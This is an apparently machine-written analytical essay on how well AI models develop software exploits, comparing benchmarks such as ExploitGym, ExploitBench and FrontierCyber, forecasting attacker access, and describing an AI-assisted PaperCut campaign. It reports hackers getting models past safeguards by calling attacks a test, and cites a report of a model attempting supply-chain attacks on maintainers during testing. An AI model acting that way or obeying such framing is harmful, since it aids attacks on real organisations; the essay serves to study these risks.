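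OpenAI could settle part of the question without a new experiment by publishing the result of every attempt at each of the 41 old flaws and 20 new ones, along with the flaw that each successful exploit used. Outsiders could then score both tests the same way and exclude successes in which the model used a different flaw it remembered instead of the intended one.

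## Whether long debugging and realistic environments hold models back

A model can know the right technique and still fail to produce a usable exploit. It may lose track of the problem during hours of debugging, or write an exploit that works on a test machine but fails on an ordinary one. Esage expected language models to fail at the debugging. The 2026 tests measured debugging ability fairly well, but they provide less evidence about how well exploits would work outside the laboratory.

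### What extra time buys

In ExploitGym's two-hour runs, GPT-5.5 ran out of time on 36% of tasks and Mythos Preview on 24%. Wang and colleagues therefore also tried a six-hour limit, but only for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 because of the cost. They plotted how many exploits each model had completed over time.

More time alone would not have helped Opus 4.6. It had about 15 exploits after half an hour and gained almost nothing afterwards, even though it often kept working. Its runs in the two-hour test lasted 67 minutes on average, so at least two-fifths of them must have continued past the half-hour mark. It also made about 286 model calls per task, compared with 102 in its successful runs. There were still exploitable flaws left to find, since other runs solved more than 200 tasks that Opus 4.6 did not.

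Mythos Preview's curve rose steeply for an hour and kept rising well after two hours, with no clear plateau. The seven models solved 190 different tasks in their two-hour runs, and the six-hour runs raised the total to 239. Nearly all of the extra 49 must have come from Mythos Preview. The extra time helped it, but with diminishing returns. If all 49 required the longer limit, each additional hour produced about 12 new exploits, compared with nearly 80 for each of the first two hours. This comparison is rough because some of the 49 may have come from a lucky second attempt, and the count leaves out any task that another model had already solved.

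Esage's doubts therefore fit Opus 4.6 much better than Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced only two months later. According to OpenAI, the time limit hardly mattered for the newer GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of the tasks these models still fail may be impossible, so it is harder to say what stops them.

Lee and Brumley measured effort in turns, where a turn is one round of reasoning followed by one use of a tool. In ExploitBench, Mythos Preview took an average of 63 turns to reach the faulty code, 139 to build its first primitive inside V8's isolated memory and 206 to build its first primitive outside that memory. These averages rise far less than the roughly tenfold increase per step that Lee and Brumley describe. However, they leave out runs that would have needed more than the 300 turns allowed, so escaping the isolated memory probably takes more than 206 turns on average.

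### Coaching and better tools

A model that gives up too soon might only need a prompt to continue. Lee and Brumley repeated ExploitBench with automatic coaching. The test software prompted a model to submit its work after 50 turns without a submission, to concentrate on its best result after three-quarters of its turns, and to continue if it stopped early. They also ran GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, which manages the model's prompts and its record of earlier work.

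| Model and conditions | Flaws with primitives inside the isolated memory | Flaws with primitives outside it | Flaws with code execution | Average cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 35 | 21 | 18 | $204 |
| Mythos Preview, coached | 37 | 27 | 16 | $299 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13 | 2 | 0 | $51 |
| GPT-5.5, coached | 22 | 1 | 0 | $67 |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 20 | 1 | 1 | $10 |
| Opus 4.7 | 12 | 0 | 0 | $30 |
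| Opus 4.7, coached | 12 | 1 | 0 | $46 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16 | 0 | 0 | $28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, coached | 8 | 0 | 0 | $20 |

With coaching, GPT-5.5 built primitives for 22 flaws instead of 13. Some of that gain may have come from submitting partial work that it would otherwise have kept to itself. But it still hardly ever got out of the isolated memory. Codex produced similar results at a fifth of the cost, plus one exploit that executed code. (Cheng and colleagues count two on the public leaderboard.)

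Lee and Brumley conclude that coaching and better tools can save time and money without removing the barrier. Codex clearly saved money, but coaching made runs more expensive for eight of the nine models. Coaching also made Gemini 3.1 Pro perform much worse, partly because service errors that ended its runs early roughly tripled.

The coaching results also help explain Opus 4.7's poor ExploitGym score, which seemed to come from stopping early. On ExploitBench, coaching raised the model's spending by about half, but the model built primitives inside the isolated memory for no more flaws than before. Telling it to continue might not have raised its ExploitGym score much either, though the two benchmarks differ enough that this would have to be tested.

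Mythos Preview achieved code execution on 18 flaws without coaching and 16 with it. Cheng and colleagues report 21 across both sets of runs, so the model exploited five flaws only without coaching and three only with it. Chance variation between runs could easily explain differences of that size.

Coaching can help only if it addresses the step at which a model is failing. Shao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond End-to-End Success*, studied this with artificial security tasks that didn't involve writing exploits. In one, an agent had to find a value on a small network, carry out several other steps and then use the value again. In many of its failed runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash had never found the value, even though its problem appeared to be reusing it. A hint about which service was which raised the share of runs that found the value to 95.4%, compared with 65.5% for runs given an uninformative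 message of the same length. The same hint lowered the share for the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash.

A failed long task is therefore poor evidence that a model can't sustain long work. The cause of failure may also change with the next model, so a bottleneck in one generation is not a safe basis for forecasting how the next will perform.

### Why kernels are hard to debug

Kernel flaws are a good test of the limits of debugging. In ExploitGym, only GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview exploited more than one of the 193 Linux kernel flaws. Wang and colleagues give four reasons why kernels are hard to exploit.

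All running programs share the kernel's memory. Other programs change that memory while an attacker tries to arrange it, so the same sequence of actions may leave a different arrangement on each run. An attacker has more control over what happens inside the target when exploiting an ordinary program.

Many kernel flaws also depend on timing. They appear only if two operations overlap in a particular way, and the attacker can't fully control when each one runs. This makes failures much less informative, because even a correct exploit fails when the timing is off. If a correct exploit would work one time in 20, an agent would need to see 59 failures in a row before it could conclude with 95% confidence that its exploit was wrong. If every failure crashed the machine and a restart took a minute, ruling out that one exploit would take about an hour.

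The kernel's behavior can also change drastically with its version and settings, so an exploit developer may need a new strategy for each build. Finally, a kernel crash leaves little information. A debugger can usually inspect an ordinary program after it crashes, but a kernel crash takes down the whole machine, so developers need a special setup to observe the kernel from outside.

Esage's argument should be strongest under these conditions. GPT-5.5's 22 exploits and Mythos Preview's full control of Windows through eight recently patched flaws show that slow and noisy feedback no longer always stops the best models, though they still fail on most kernel flaws. But ExploitGym's agents worked on a virtual machine they could reset at any time, so a crash set them back much less than it otherwise would have.

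### What the tests simplify

Resets are one of several ways the benchmarks differ from real attacks. Some of these differences make models look more dangerous than they are, and others make them look less capable than they are.

| Feature of the test | Where it applies | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| A JavaScript engine without the rest of the browser | ExploitBench and ExploitGym | Too high, because there is no outer sandbox to escape |
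| Mitigations off | ExploitGym's main test | Too high |
| A supplied PoC or patch | ExploitGym supplies a PoC, ExploitBench a patch | Too high for zero-days, but closer to reality for N-days |
| An exact copy of the target and unlimited resets | Both | Too high for live or unfamiliar systems, but about right for software anyone can download |
| One two-hour attempt, or three attempts of 300 turns | ExploitGym and ExploitBench respectively | Too low for a patient attacker |
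| Credit only for the assigned flaw | ExploitGym | Too low for an attacker who can use any flaw |
| No specialist exploit tools or expert help | ExploitGym | Too low for a professional team |

ExploitBench's scoring also inflates models' results at its middle stages. A model keeps credit for every capability it has demonstrated, even if each came from a separate submission. It can therefore get credit for reading protected memory with one script and writing to it with another, without ever making the two work together. Code execution results are harder to inflate this way because one working exploit has to combine the capabilities.

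We can't add up these biases to correct the score, because their importance depends on the attacker. A well-funded team attacking a popular browser can download an exact copy, choose the most promising flaw and work for weeks. Apart from the missing sandbox, the benchmarks probably understate what a model could contribute to that team. For an attack on a hospital device that nobody can copy, the same scores could be far too high.

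### Rerunning the exploits with mitigations on

Turning off mitigations is the simplification with the clearest measured effect. Wang and colleagues had each model retry the tasks it had solved with mitigations off, this time with them on. For ordinary programs and V8, they turned on memory address randomization and one further defence, which for V8 was its isolated memory. For the kernel, they randomized its location and restricted access to features that expose more of it to attack.

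| Exploits before and after | Ordinary programs | V8 | Linux kernel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 107 → 25 | 38 → 17 | 12 → 3 | 157 → 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 → 10 | 27 → 3 | 22 → 8 | 120 → 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 → 2 | 15 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 54 → 3 |

Mythos Preview kept 29% of its successes and GPT-5.5 kept about 18%. The other four models kept none of their 38 combined successes. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 differed most in V8, where Mythos Preview kept nearly half of its exploits and GPT-5.5 kept only one in nine. ExploitBench showed the same gap between the two models.

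The totals with mitigations on are probably too low, because the researchers reran only the tasks that models had already solved. A model might have solved some of the other tasks on a second try, even with mitigations on. Mythos Preview's 45 out of 898 is therefore a minimum for its success rate against protected software.

The rerun may also exaggerate how many exploits the mitigations stopped. Models don't succeed every time, so some of the 157 tasks would have failed on a second attempt even with nothing changed. If Mythos Preview could repeat 80% of its successes with mitigations off, chance alone would reduce the total to about 126, and the 45 successes with mitigations on would be 36% of that. A second run with mitigations off would have separated the effect of chance from the effect of the mitigations.

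Even with these uncertainties, the drop is large. In the spring, mitigations still stopped most of the exploits that the best models could write, although agents sometimes got past them, often with known techniques.

### FrontierCyber's real systems

Irregular's *FrontierCyber* benchmark avoids several of these simplifications. Its agents attack real phones, routers, databases and other software, and no one plants a flaw or tells them where to look. Example goals include reaching a phone's contacts from its browser, or building a web page that runs code on the computer of anyone who opens it. Every run starts from the same state, and the agent receives a hidden value only if it achieves the goal. The targets keep their normal defences where the test setup allows.

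Irregular tested GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on the same set of 226 tasks.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |
| All tasks | 34 of 226 (15%) | 86 of 226 (38%) |

Chance is very unlikely to explain the rise from 34 to 86. Real systems change as companies patch them and researchers publish new flaws, so Irregular warns that scores are comparable only when models attempt the same version of the benchmark at the same time. It is less clear how much of the improvement was in exploitation. An agent usually has to find a flaw before it can exploit it, and a failed task may mean it did neither. Some tasks use old software versions with known flaws, which would isolate exploitation better, but Irregular does not give separate scores for them. It also doesn't report the number of attempts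 or the budget per task.

Sol solved none of the elite tasks, but there were too few of them to show a firm limit. Irregular doesn't say how many tasks each group contains. Sol solved 34 tasks in total and no more than 17% of any group, so the easy, medium and hard groups must contain at least 195 tasks between them. That leaves at most 31 elite tasks. If there were 31 equally difficult tasks, a model with a true success rate of 9% would still fail all of them about one time in 20. If there were only ten, the same would be true of a model with a 26% success rate.

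The difficulty groups are also predictions, which Irregular makes before any model runs, using features such as the complexity of the software, the strength of its mitigations and how thoroughly people have already examined it. But Sol did about equally well on the easy, medium and hard tasks, and Astra solved a larger share of the hard tasks than of the medium ones. An elite label is therefore weak evidence of how close a model is to success.

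Even FrontierCyber doesn't always reproduce a complete target. Astra found a flaw in a common browser's JavaScript engine and used it to run code, but this was not a full exploit chain because Irregular had switched off the browser's content sandbox.

Irregular's other tests suggest that long tasks are becoming less of an obstacle. On ten multi-stage attack scenarios, which require an agent to plan and recover from its own failures, Astra succeeded in 59% of attempts on average and Sol in 27%. Astra completed nine of the ten at least once. But it was barely better than Sol on a set of tasks about evading detection, scoring 52% to Sol's 51%. Unlimited resets hide this weakness, because an agent that can fail privately doesn't need to avoid being noticed.

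### Success against hardened systems

Irregular concluded that Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". OpenAI reported seemingly contrary results from tests led by experts. Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and built a full exploit chain, so that just opening a web page file ran commands on the computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

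The time it takes to develop an exploit may explain part of the disagreement. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, the first working browser chain took 29 hours. The investigators then found that their copy of the browser lacked some of the mitigations in the public version. Astra adapted its exploit to the public version in another 12 hours. The operating system exploit took less than 12 hours.

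The experts may also have given Astra direction that Irregular's agents didn't get, and the two groups may mean different things by "hardened". OpenAI is withholding the products' names while the flaws may still be unpatched, so outsiders can't yet compare the targets.

The browser case is still strong evidence that an exploit developed in an unrealistic test environment can be useful. Adapting the exploit to the mitigations missing from that environment added about 40% to the working time. A benchmark with a two-hour limit would have recorded both the original attack and the adaptation as failures.

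Long debugging is no longer a general barrier for the strongest models on software they can copy and crash as often as they like. It still makes exploits slow and expensive, and models fail on many kernel flaws and most hard FrontierCyber tasks. Real targets are a more lasting obstacle than debugging when an agent can't obtain a copy, must avoid detection or has only one chance.

### Whether agents can build their own test environments

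An agent that lacks a copy could build one. Researchers already use agents for parts of this work. Wang and colleagues had Opus 4.6 write PoCs for flaws that came without one, then checked the results by hand. They also worked with agents to cut complete kernel exploits down to inputs that only triggered the flaw. *CyberGym-E2E*, a benchmark for finding, triggering and patching real flaws, relies on an automated pipeline that includes agents.

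However, making an old program run is difficult even with its source code. Wang and colleagues could validate only 185 of 403 candidate V8 flaws for their benchmark. Lee and Brumley fixed the date of every supporting package in ExploitBench, because a changed component can alter how a flaw behaves. An agent that used a slightly different package might build an exploit that worked only on its own copy of the program.

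Astra made a simple practice environment during one of Irregular's phone tests. It had found a flaw that let an app with permission to read text messages also change or delete them. Irregular reports that Astra tested the flaw on databases belonging to apps it controlled before touching the target message. But Astra already had a real phone to work with, so it had to create only a small part of the environment.

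The agent Suiche set to work on Apple's defences had less success with its simulated Mac, which it apparently failed to make realistic enough.

None of these cases measures how well an agent can recreate an unfamiliar target. Researchers could test this by giving one group of agents an exact copy of a system and another group only its name, version and public documentation. Each group would prepare an exploit, then get one attempt at the real system. If the second group did almost as well, attackers' lack of an exact copy would offer defenders little protection. That result seems likely within a few model generations for common open-source software. It seems much less likely for a device with unpublished firmware or a network with unknown settings, because the agent would have to learn about the target before reproducing it, and probing it too closely might alert the defenders.

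## Whether what is hard for people is hard for AI

Many people expect AI to master exploitation later than patching because human experts usually spend longer exploiting a memory flaw than patching it. This conclusion follows only if AI finds tasks hard in roughly the same order as people do.

Tasks can have the same order of difficulty for people and AI even when AI has become much better than people at them. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes hacking exercises that novices and technically trained people found very difficult, even with eight hours and the best chatbots of August 2025. People without security expertise can now solve all of them by giving the work to an AI agent. The exercises that people found hardest may still have been the last ones AI became able to solve.

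### Time horizons for cyber tasks

Some of the best-known forecasts of AI progress rank tasks by how long they take people. A model's time horizon is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes at a chosen success rate. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, popularized the method with software tasks. Researchers estimate how long each task takes an expert, record which tasks the model completes, and fit a curve of success against human time. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

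AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* applies this method to small, self-contained tasks in which a model must find and exploit weaknesses. AISI timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. With a stricter 80% success rate and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, based on models released since late 2024, and it stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out.

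Lyptus Research, an AI safety organisation, found a similar pace using 291 tasks, with time estimates that ten security professionals helped calibrate. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 452*, reports that the 50% horizon doubled every 9.8 months across models released since 2019, and every 5.7 months across those released since 2024. Opus 4.6 reached a horizon of 3.2 hours and GPT-5.3 Codex reached 3.1 hours.

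These horizons depend heavily on how much computation the model is allowed. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the horizon of GPT-5.3 Codex rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when Lyptus allowed ten million tokens instead of two million. At a doubling time of 5.7 months, that equals about ten months of progress.

A forecaster can turn a doubling time into a predicted lag. Suppose an expert needs two hours to patch a flaw and 16 hours to exploit it. The exploit takes eight times as long, which is three doublings. Models should therefore reach a given success rate on the exploit about 14 months after they reach it on the patch with AISI's doubling time, or 17 months with Lyptus's. This assumes that an hour of expert patching is as hard for AI as an hour of expert exploitation.

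Neither study tests that assumption, because neither gives separate time horizons for discovery and exploitation. AISI's tasks combine the two. Lyptus's include CyberGym, where a model only has to trigger a known flaw, and CVE-Bench, where it has to exploit one. The doubling time for the mixture might look the same whether exploitation is catching up with discovery or falling behind it.

Forecast dates can also be badly wrong. Xiao and colleagues write that software companies planned their patching on the assumption that turning a patch into an exploit takes weeks of expert work. If it takes one 40-hour week, Opus 4.6's 3.2-hour horizon would have to double about 3.6 times to reach that length, which would take 21 months at Lyptus's pace. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced two months after Opus 4.6, exploited 8 of 18 Firefox flaws from their patches when given three attempts at each.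 The order of difficulty may still have been right. A general jump in ability brings every date forward without changing which task comes first, and AISI found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well ahead of the trend on its own tasks too.

### How well human time predicts success

AISI calls horizons "inexact predictors of performance" because AI struggles with some tasks that people finish quickly, and easily completes others that people find hard. AISI doesn't report how closely human completion time correlates with AI success across tasks. Lyptus has published its data, so outsiders could calculate this for Lyptus's tasks.

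Even when the fitted curve is perfect, a model can fail a short task and complete a longer one. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of three hours and its odds of success halve each time the human time doubles. It then completes 80% of 45-minute tasks and 20% of 12-hour tasks. If we pick one task of each length at random, and the results are independent, there is a 4% chance that the model fails the short task and completes the long one. For a three-hour task and a 12-hour task, the chance is 10%.

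How long a task takes a human expert no longer predicts how well the best models do on AISI's hardest tasks. Only six of these tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 completed five on every attempt, and did the same on the sixth once AISI removed the token limit. AISI therefore can't tell how quickly these models' success rates would fall on longer tasks.

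An hour of human work also isn't a fixed unit of difficulty across fields. Clark describes MIT research on about 3,000 tasks from ordinary jobs, in which success fell surprisingly slowly as tasks got longer. By the third quarter of 2025, the best models completed half of the tasks that take a worker a week. Several months later, Lyptus's 50% horizon for hacking was only about three hours. The standards for success differed, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The rate of progress may differ by field too. *Think Fast* (2026) estimated horizons for models answering without written reasoning and found doubling times ranging from 246 to 387 days across task categories, although these estimates are noisy.

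The result also depends on whose time the researchers measure. Peters (2025), in *ai task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, estimated a 50% horizon of six minutes, doubling about every five months. At that pace it would have reached about 18 minutes by February 2026, a tenth of what Lyptus found. Many of his times came from hacking contests, where the first recorded solution belongs to the fastest team rather than a typical expert. In a later discussion, Peters agreed that this could be a significant reason his horizons were so much shorter than METR's for software. His *extending cyber task horizons* (2025) explains that all of his longer tasks came from contests. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) uses an even more selective standard, the top 1% of human teams in a contest that more than 8,000 teams entered.

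If contest winners took a quarter as long as a typical expert on every task, every horizon would be four times too short, but the doubling time would be correct. If they were ten times faster on some tasks and only twice as fast on others, the tasks could be ranked in the wrong order of difficulty.

### How close agreement can hide a reversal

Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree. It is 1 when they are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other and around 0 when they are unrelated. If *d* is the difference between a task's two ranks and *n* is the number of tasks, the coefficient is 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)).

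The following ranks are invented, with 1 as the easiest task.

| Task | Rank for experts | Rank for AI | *d*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger a flaw from its description | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Find a flaw in a small program | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Stop a known crash | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Patch a flaw without changing what the program does | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Exploit a flaw | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 4, so the coefficient is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8, which is close agreement. The experts' order and AI's order match on eight of the ten pairs of tasks. But one of the two reversed pairs is exploiting a flaw and patching it properly. A forecaster who relied on the experts' order would expect AI to lag in exploitation, but in this example AI learns to exploit flaws before it learns to patch them properly.

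With more tasks, the coefficient can be even more misleading. Suppose 100 tasks are ranked by how hard they are for people, and AI's ranking differs only in that each odd-numbered task trades places with the next one. Then 50 pairs are in the wrong order, yet the coefficient is 0.9994. Studies of time horizons cover a wide range of tasks, from half a second to 25 hours in Peters's, and almost any sensible measure of difficulty would rank the longest tasks above the shortest. That agreement is little help in predicting whether AI will manage a four-hour patch before a six-hour exploit.

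### Evidence that the orders agree

Models did take longer to succeed at tasks designed for experts, but the delay was short. In Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, the hard tasks require advanced skills, such as combining several vulnerabilities or working out an undocumented protocol. Models scored near zero on these tasks until mid-2025, but by late autumn they were succeeding about 60% of the time.

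ExploitGym also seems to support the human order of difficulty. Security researchers generally regard kernels and browser engines as harder targets than ordinary programs, and across the seven models Wang and colleagues counted 246 exploits in ordinary programs, 87 in V8 and 36 in the Linux kernel. However, the benchmark has far more tasks on ordinary programs than on V8 or the kernel, so the next table divides each model's exploits in each area by the number of tasks in that area.

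| Model | Ordinary programs | V8 | Linux kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 20.6% | 20.5% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.7% | 14.6% | 11.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.3% | 8.1% | 0.5% |
| Opus 4.6 | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Mythos Preview, mitigations on | 4.8% | 9.2% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.5, mitigations on | 1.9% | 1.6% | 4.1% |

With mitigations off, the kernel was the hardest area for all four models, but V8 was no harder than ordinary programs for the three strongest. Wang and colleagues call V8 "substantially harder", which may still be true for flaws of the same quality. Many of the flaws in ordinary programs came from fuzzing and may be impossible to exploit, while some of the V8 flaws came from human reporters, who tend to find more serious ones. The models did better on the human-reported V8 flaws than on those found by fuzzers. Some of the kernel flaws came from a Google programme that had already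 received working exploits for them, so the kernel may be even harder, relative to the other areas, than the table shows.

With mitigations on, the results no longer follow the order of difficulty for people. Mythos Preview's highest success rate was on V8, and GPT-5.5's was on the kernel. The order can therefore change with the test conditions, but these results don't show that protected kernels are easier than protected programs, because the rates are minimums based on as few as three exploits and the mitigations differed between areas.

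### Evidence that the orders differ

In one test of GPT-4, an earlier model, finding flaws was apparently harder than exploiting them, contrary to the main expectation behind the lag. *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) tested the model on publicly disclosed flaws, many of them in web software. GPT-4 exploited 87% of the flaws when given their public descriptions and 7% without them.

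The descriptions may also have helped GPT-4 carry out the attacks, so some of that drop could be because exploitation was harder without them. Experts might well have struggled at the same point, because once someone has found a web flaw, exploiting it can take a single request. The study is therefore better evidence against treating exploitation as one difficult skill than against using human difficulty as a guide to what AI finds hard.

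Mythos Preview exploited more ExploitGym flaws overall, but GPT-5.5 exploited more in the kernel, 22 to 12. If the two were equally good at kernels, chance would produce a gap that large roughly one time in ten. GPT-5.5 also led on the kernel with mitigations on. If the difference is real, no single ranking of the three areas by difficulty, including people's, can predict both models' results.

The two models also succeeded on partly different flaws. Both exploited 91, but of the seven models tested, only Mythos Preview exploited another 56 and only GPT-5.5 exploited another 26. GPT-5.5 exploited 29 flaws that Mythos Preview did not, nearly a quarter of GPT-5.5's successes. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models use different strategies, and that an attacker running several models would exploit more flaws than one using only the best model. But each model had only one attempt at each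 flaw in that test, so Mythos Preview might have exploited some of the 29 on a second try.

GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview still shared 91 successes, far more than the 32 or so expected if they had succeeded independently on the 584 tasks that Epoch AI treats as exploitable. At least one of the two also exploited all but four of the 61 flaws that the five weaker models exploited between them. So AI models seem to share a rough order of difficulty, with many exceptions. ExploitGym has no expert working times for the same flaws, so we can't tell how closely that order matches the human one.

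Human reasoning about a kind of bug may also predict how well one generation of models exploits it, but not how well the next does. In ExploitBench, the public models did best on flaws in which V8 confuses types of data while running WebAssembly, a compact format for programs on web pages. Lee and Brumley say this is because WebAssembly's type system is small, the relevant code lies close together and the route to a primitive is short. Compiler flaws, which depend on several rounds of optimisation, would probably be harder for a human researcher too.

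Mythos Preview's 18 successes included six of the WebAssembly flaws and three of the compiler flaws. Lee and Brumley conclude that the kind of bug matters much less once a model can reliably build primitives outside V8's isolated memory. The evidence is thin, because the other nine successes came from an older set of flaws that they count separately. Without knowing what kinds those were, we can't tell how much Mythos Preview's success still depended on the kind of bug.

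Microsoft rates how likely somebody is to exploit each flaw it announces, which allows a more direct comparison with expert judgement. It had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws in Xiao and colleagues' test "Exploitation Less Likely" or "Exploitation Unlikely". Mythos Preview produced PoCs for 13 of those 14, compared with five of the other seven. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the ratings, which Microsoft calibrated to human researchers, may have to change.

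But the PoCs only crashed Windows, so Microsoft could still be right that a flaw is hard to exploit even if a model can trigger it in minutes. The exploits are better evidence. Mythos Preview gained full control through eight of the 21 flaws, including one that Microsoft had rated "Exploitation Unlikely". If it exploited only flaws for which it had also produced a PoC, at most five of the eight exploits used flaws with higher ratings, so at least three used flaws from the group of 14.

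Mythos Preview may have exploited five of the seven flaws with higher ratings (71%) and three of the 14 with lower ratings (21%), in which case Microsoft's ratings predicted its results well. Or all eight exploits may have used flaws with lower ratings, in which case the ratings predicted the opposite of what happened. Anthropic could settle this by publishing the rating of each flaw that the model exploited.

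### When human difficulty is a usable guide

Human working time is most useful for predicting which of two tasks AI will find harder when the tasks' working times are far apart. Suppose a task's difficulty for AI, expressed in hours, is within a factor of four of its human working time about two-thirds of the time, and that the errors, measured in doublings, follow a bell curve. The chance that AI finds the longer task easier then depends on how many times longer it takes an expert.

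| Longer task's human time | Chance that AI finds it easier |
|---|---|
| 2 times the shorter task's | 36% |
| 4 times | 24% |
| 8 times | 14% |
| 32 times | 4% |

The factor of four is invented, but researchers could use Lyptus's data to replace it with a measured one. If it is roughly right, a forecaster should have little confidence when comparing a one-day task with a two-day task, but could be fairly sure when comparing a one-hour task with one that takes a working week.

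How well human time predicts a task's difficulty for AI depends on why the task takes people so long. Some causes of difficulty affect both people and AI, such as a long chain of steps that all have to work, or crashes that reveal little. Others mainly affect people, such as the tedious puzzles and arbitrary facts that Ptacek thinks take up most of an exploit developer's time. When an expert spends most of their time on such work, the hours they take will overstate how hard the task is for AI.

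How hard flaws are for people is also a better guide to AI's average performance across many flaws than to its performance on any one. With mitigations off, the Linux kernel was the hardest area for all seven models, or tied for hardest for some of the weakest, yet individual models exploited kernel flaws while failing on hundreds of ordinary programs. An expert's opinion that a particular flaw is impractical to exploit is even weaker evidence. Mythos Preview succeeded with the plan that Lee had rejected as too complex.

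Whether human times predict an exploitation lag therefore depends on the kind of flaw. A memory error in a browser may take people hours to patch and weeks to exploit, so AI will probably learn to patch such errors before it learns to exploit them. But an expert could write the single-request attack on BountyBench's web service in minutes, probably less time than it takes to write and test the fix, so human difficulty gives no reason to expect a lag there.

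## How far attackers outside the laboratories lag behind

Defenders can't tell from a model's high exploit score in a laboratory when criminals will have the same ability. An attacker also needs access to a capable model, a vulnerable system within reach, a way to deliver the exploit and a reason to attack. If any of these is missing, attacks may come long after a model can first write the exploit. But some attackers don't have to wait for the best models, because they can start with easy flaws.

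### When attackers get capable models

In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues forecast that models as capable as Mythos Preview would be widely available in 6 to 12 months, or between 22 November 2026 and 22 May 2027. By December that period had only just begun, and whether the forecast is correct depends on what "widely available" means.

The forecast came true early if it means that customers can use a model with comparable skills. GPT-5.6 Sol scored well above Mythos Preview on ExploitGym, though with more time per task. By July, researchers outside OpenAI were working with it. The security company Searchlight Cyber says it used the model's Ultra version to find a way to take over WordPress sites without logging in. This took about ten hours and $25 of computation, not counting the researchers' time. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Build WordPress Exploit Using OpenAI's GPT* describes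 the result as a full exploit chain. The chain combined a mix-up in how WordPress routes requests with a database flaw, so it isn't evidence of skill at corrupting memory. By September, Anthropic was also offering Fable 5.1, the public version of Mythos 5.1.

But these customers have to work within the developers' safeguards. Deployed safeguards blocked most exploit requests in testing, though attackers sometimes get around them. Mother Jones' *AI helped find a critical bug affecting huge swathes of the internet* (2026) cites a report that hackers used models from Anthropic, Moonshot and Elon Musk's AI company to largely automate attacks on 400 Latin American financial institutions. The hackers apparently persuaded the models that the work was a test in a harmless environment. Automating an attack doesn't require a new exploit, so the case is better evidence about safeguards than about exploit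 skill.

On a stricter reading, the forecast requires an open-weight model at Mythos Preview's level. Developers of such models publish the weights (the numbers that training produces), so anyone with suitable hardware can run the model and remove its safeguards. AISI estimated in July 2026 that two leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier on cyber tasks. Mother Jones puts the usual lag across all abilities at 6 to 12 months.

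The gap looked wider in tests of exploitation alone. GLM-5.1, the only open-weight model in Wang and colleagues' main ExploitGym test, solved four tasks, and the newer Kimi K3 built no exploits in Wijayadi and colleagues' test. These scores are too close to zero to convert into a lag in months.

AISI's estimate also gives different dates depending on how one treats Mythos Preview's sudden improvement. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, so a delay of four to seven months would bring open-weight models to its level between August and November 2026. But Epoch AI put Mythos Preview seven months ahead of the earlier trend. If open-weight models stayed four to seven months behind that trend, they would match Mythos Preview between March and June 2027. So on the stricter reading, the forecast may still come true, but it will have failed if no open-weight model matches Mythos Preview at exploit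 development by 22 May 2027.

### The PaperCut campaign

One of the best-documented AI-assisted attacks of 2026 relied on a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. GreyNoise, a company that runs decoy systems to study attackers, had been watching the attacker's server since July. On 31 August the attacker, probably a Russian speaker, began work on two flaws in PaperCut, a print-management program. Together the flaws let an outsider run code on a PaperCut server without logging in. The attacker ran hundreds of agents through OpenAI's Codex tool, with the DeepSeek model in place of OpenAI's own.

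The attacker downloaded PaperCut's security advisory and compared the vulnerable and patched versions of the program. Anyone can obtain the software, so within two hours the attacker had a private copy of a vulnerable server to practise on. The attacker broke into the first real victim's system just under four hours after the work began. When the full campaign started the next morning, the agents broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour. They eventually compromised at least 440 systems, belonging to 395 identified organisations and some that GreyNoise could not name.

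| Furthest the attacker is known to have got | Systems that reached this stage |
|---|---|
| Broke into the PaperCut server | 440 |
| Collected login credentials | 280 |
| Took secrets from the operating system or network | 147 |
| Gained full control of the organisation's Windows network | 12 |

GreyNoise observed the break-ins and the tools directly, but the account of how AI contributed is partly inferred from files the attacker left in an open web directory. Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* describes progress notes written from the perspective of an assistant working for a user. One note recorded that the user had interrupted a long scan, and it also listed the improvements to make next. These notes are good evidence that a model did much of the programming under a person's supervision.

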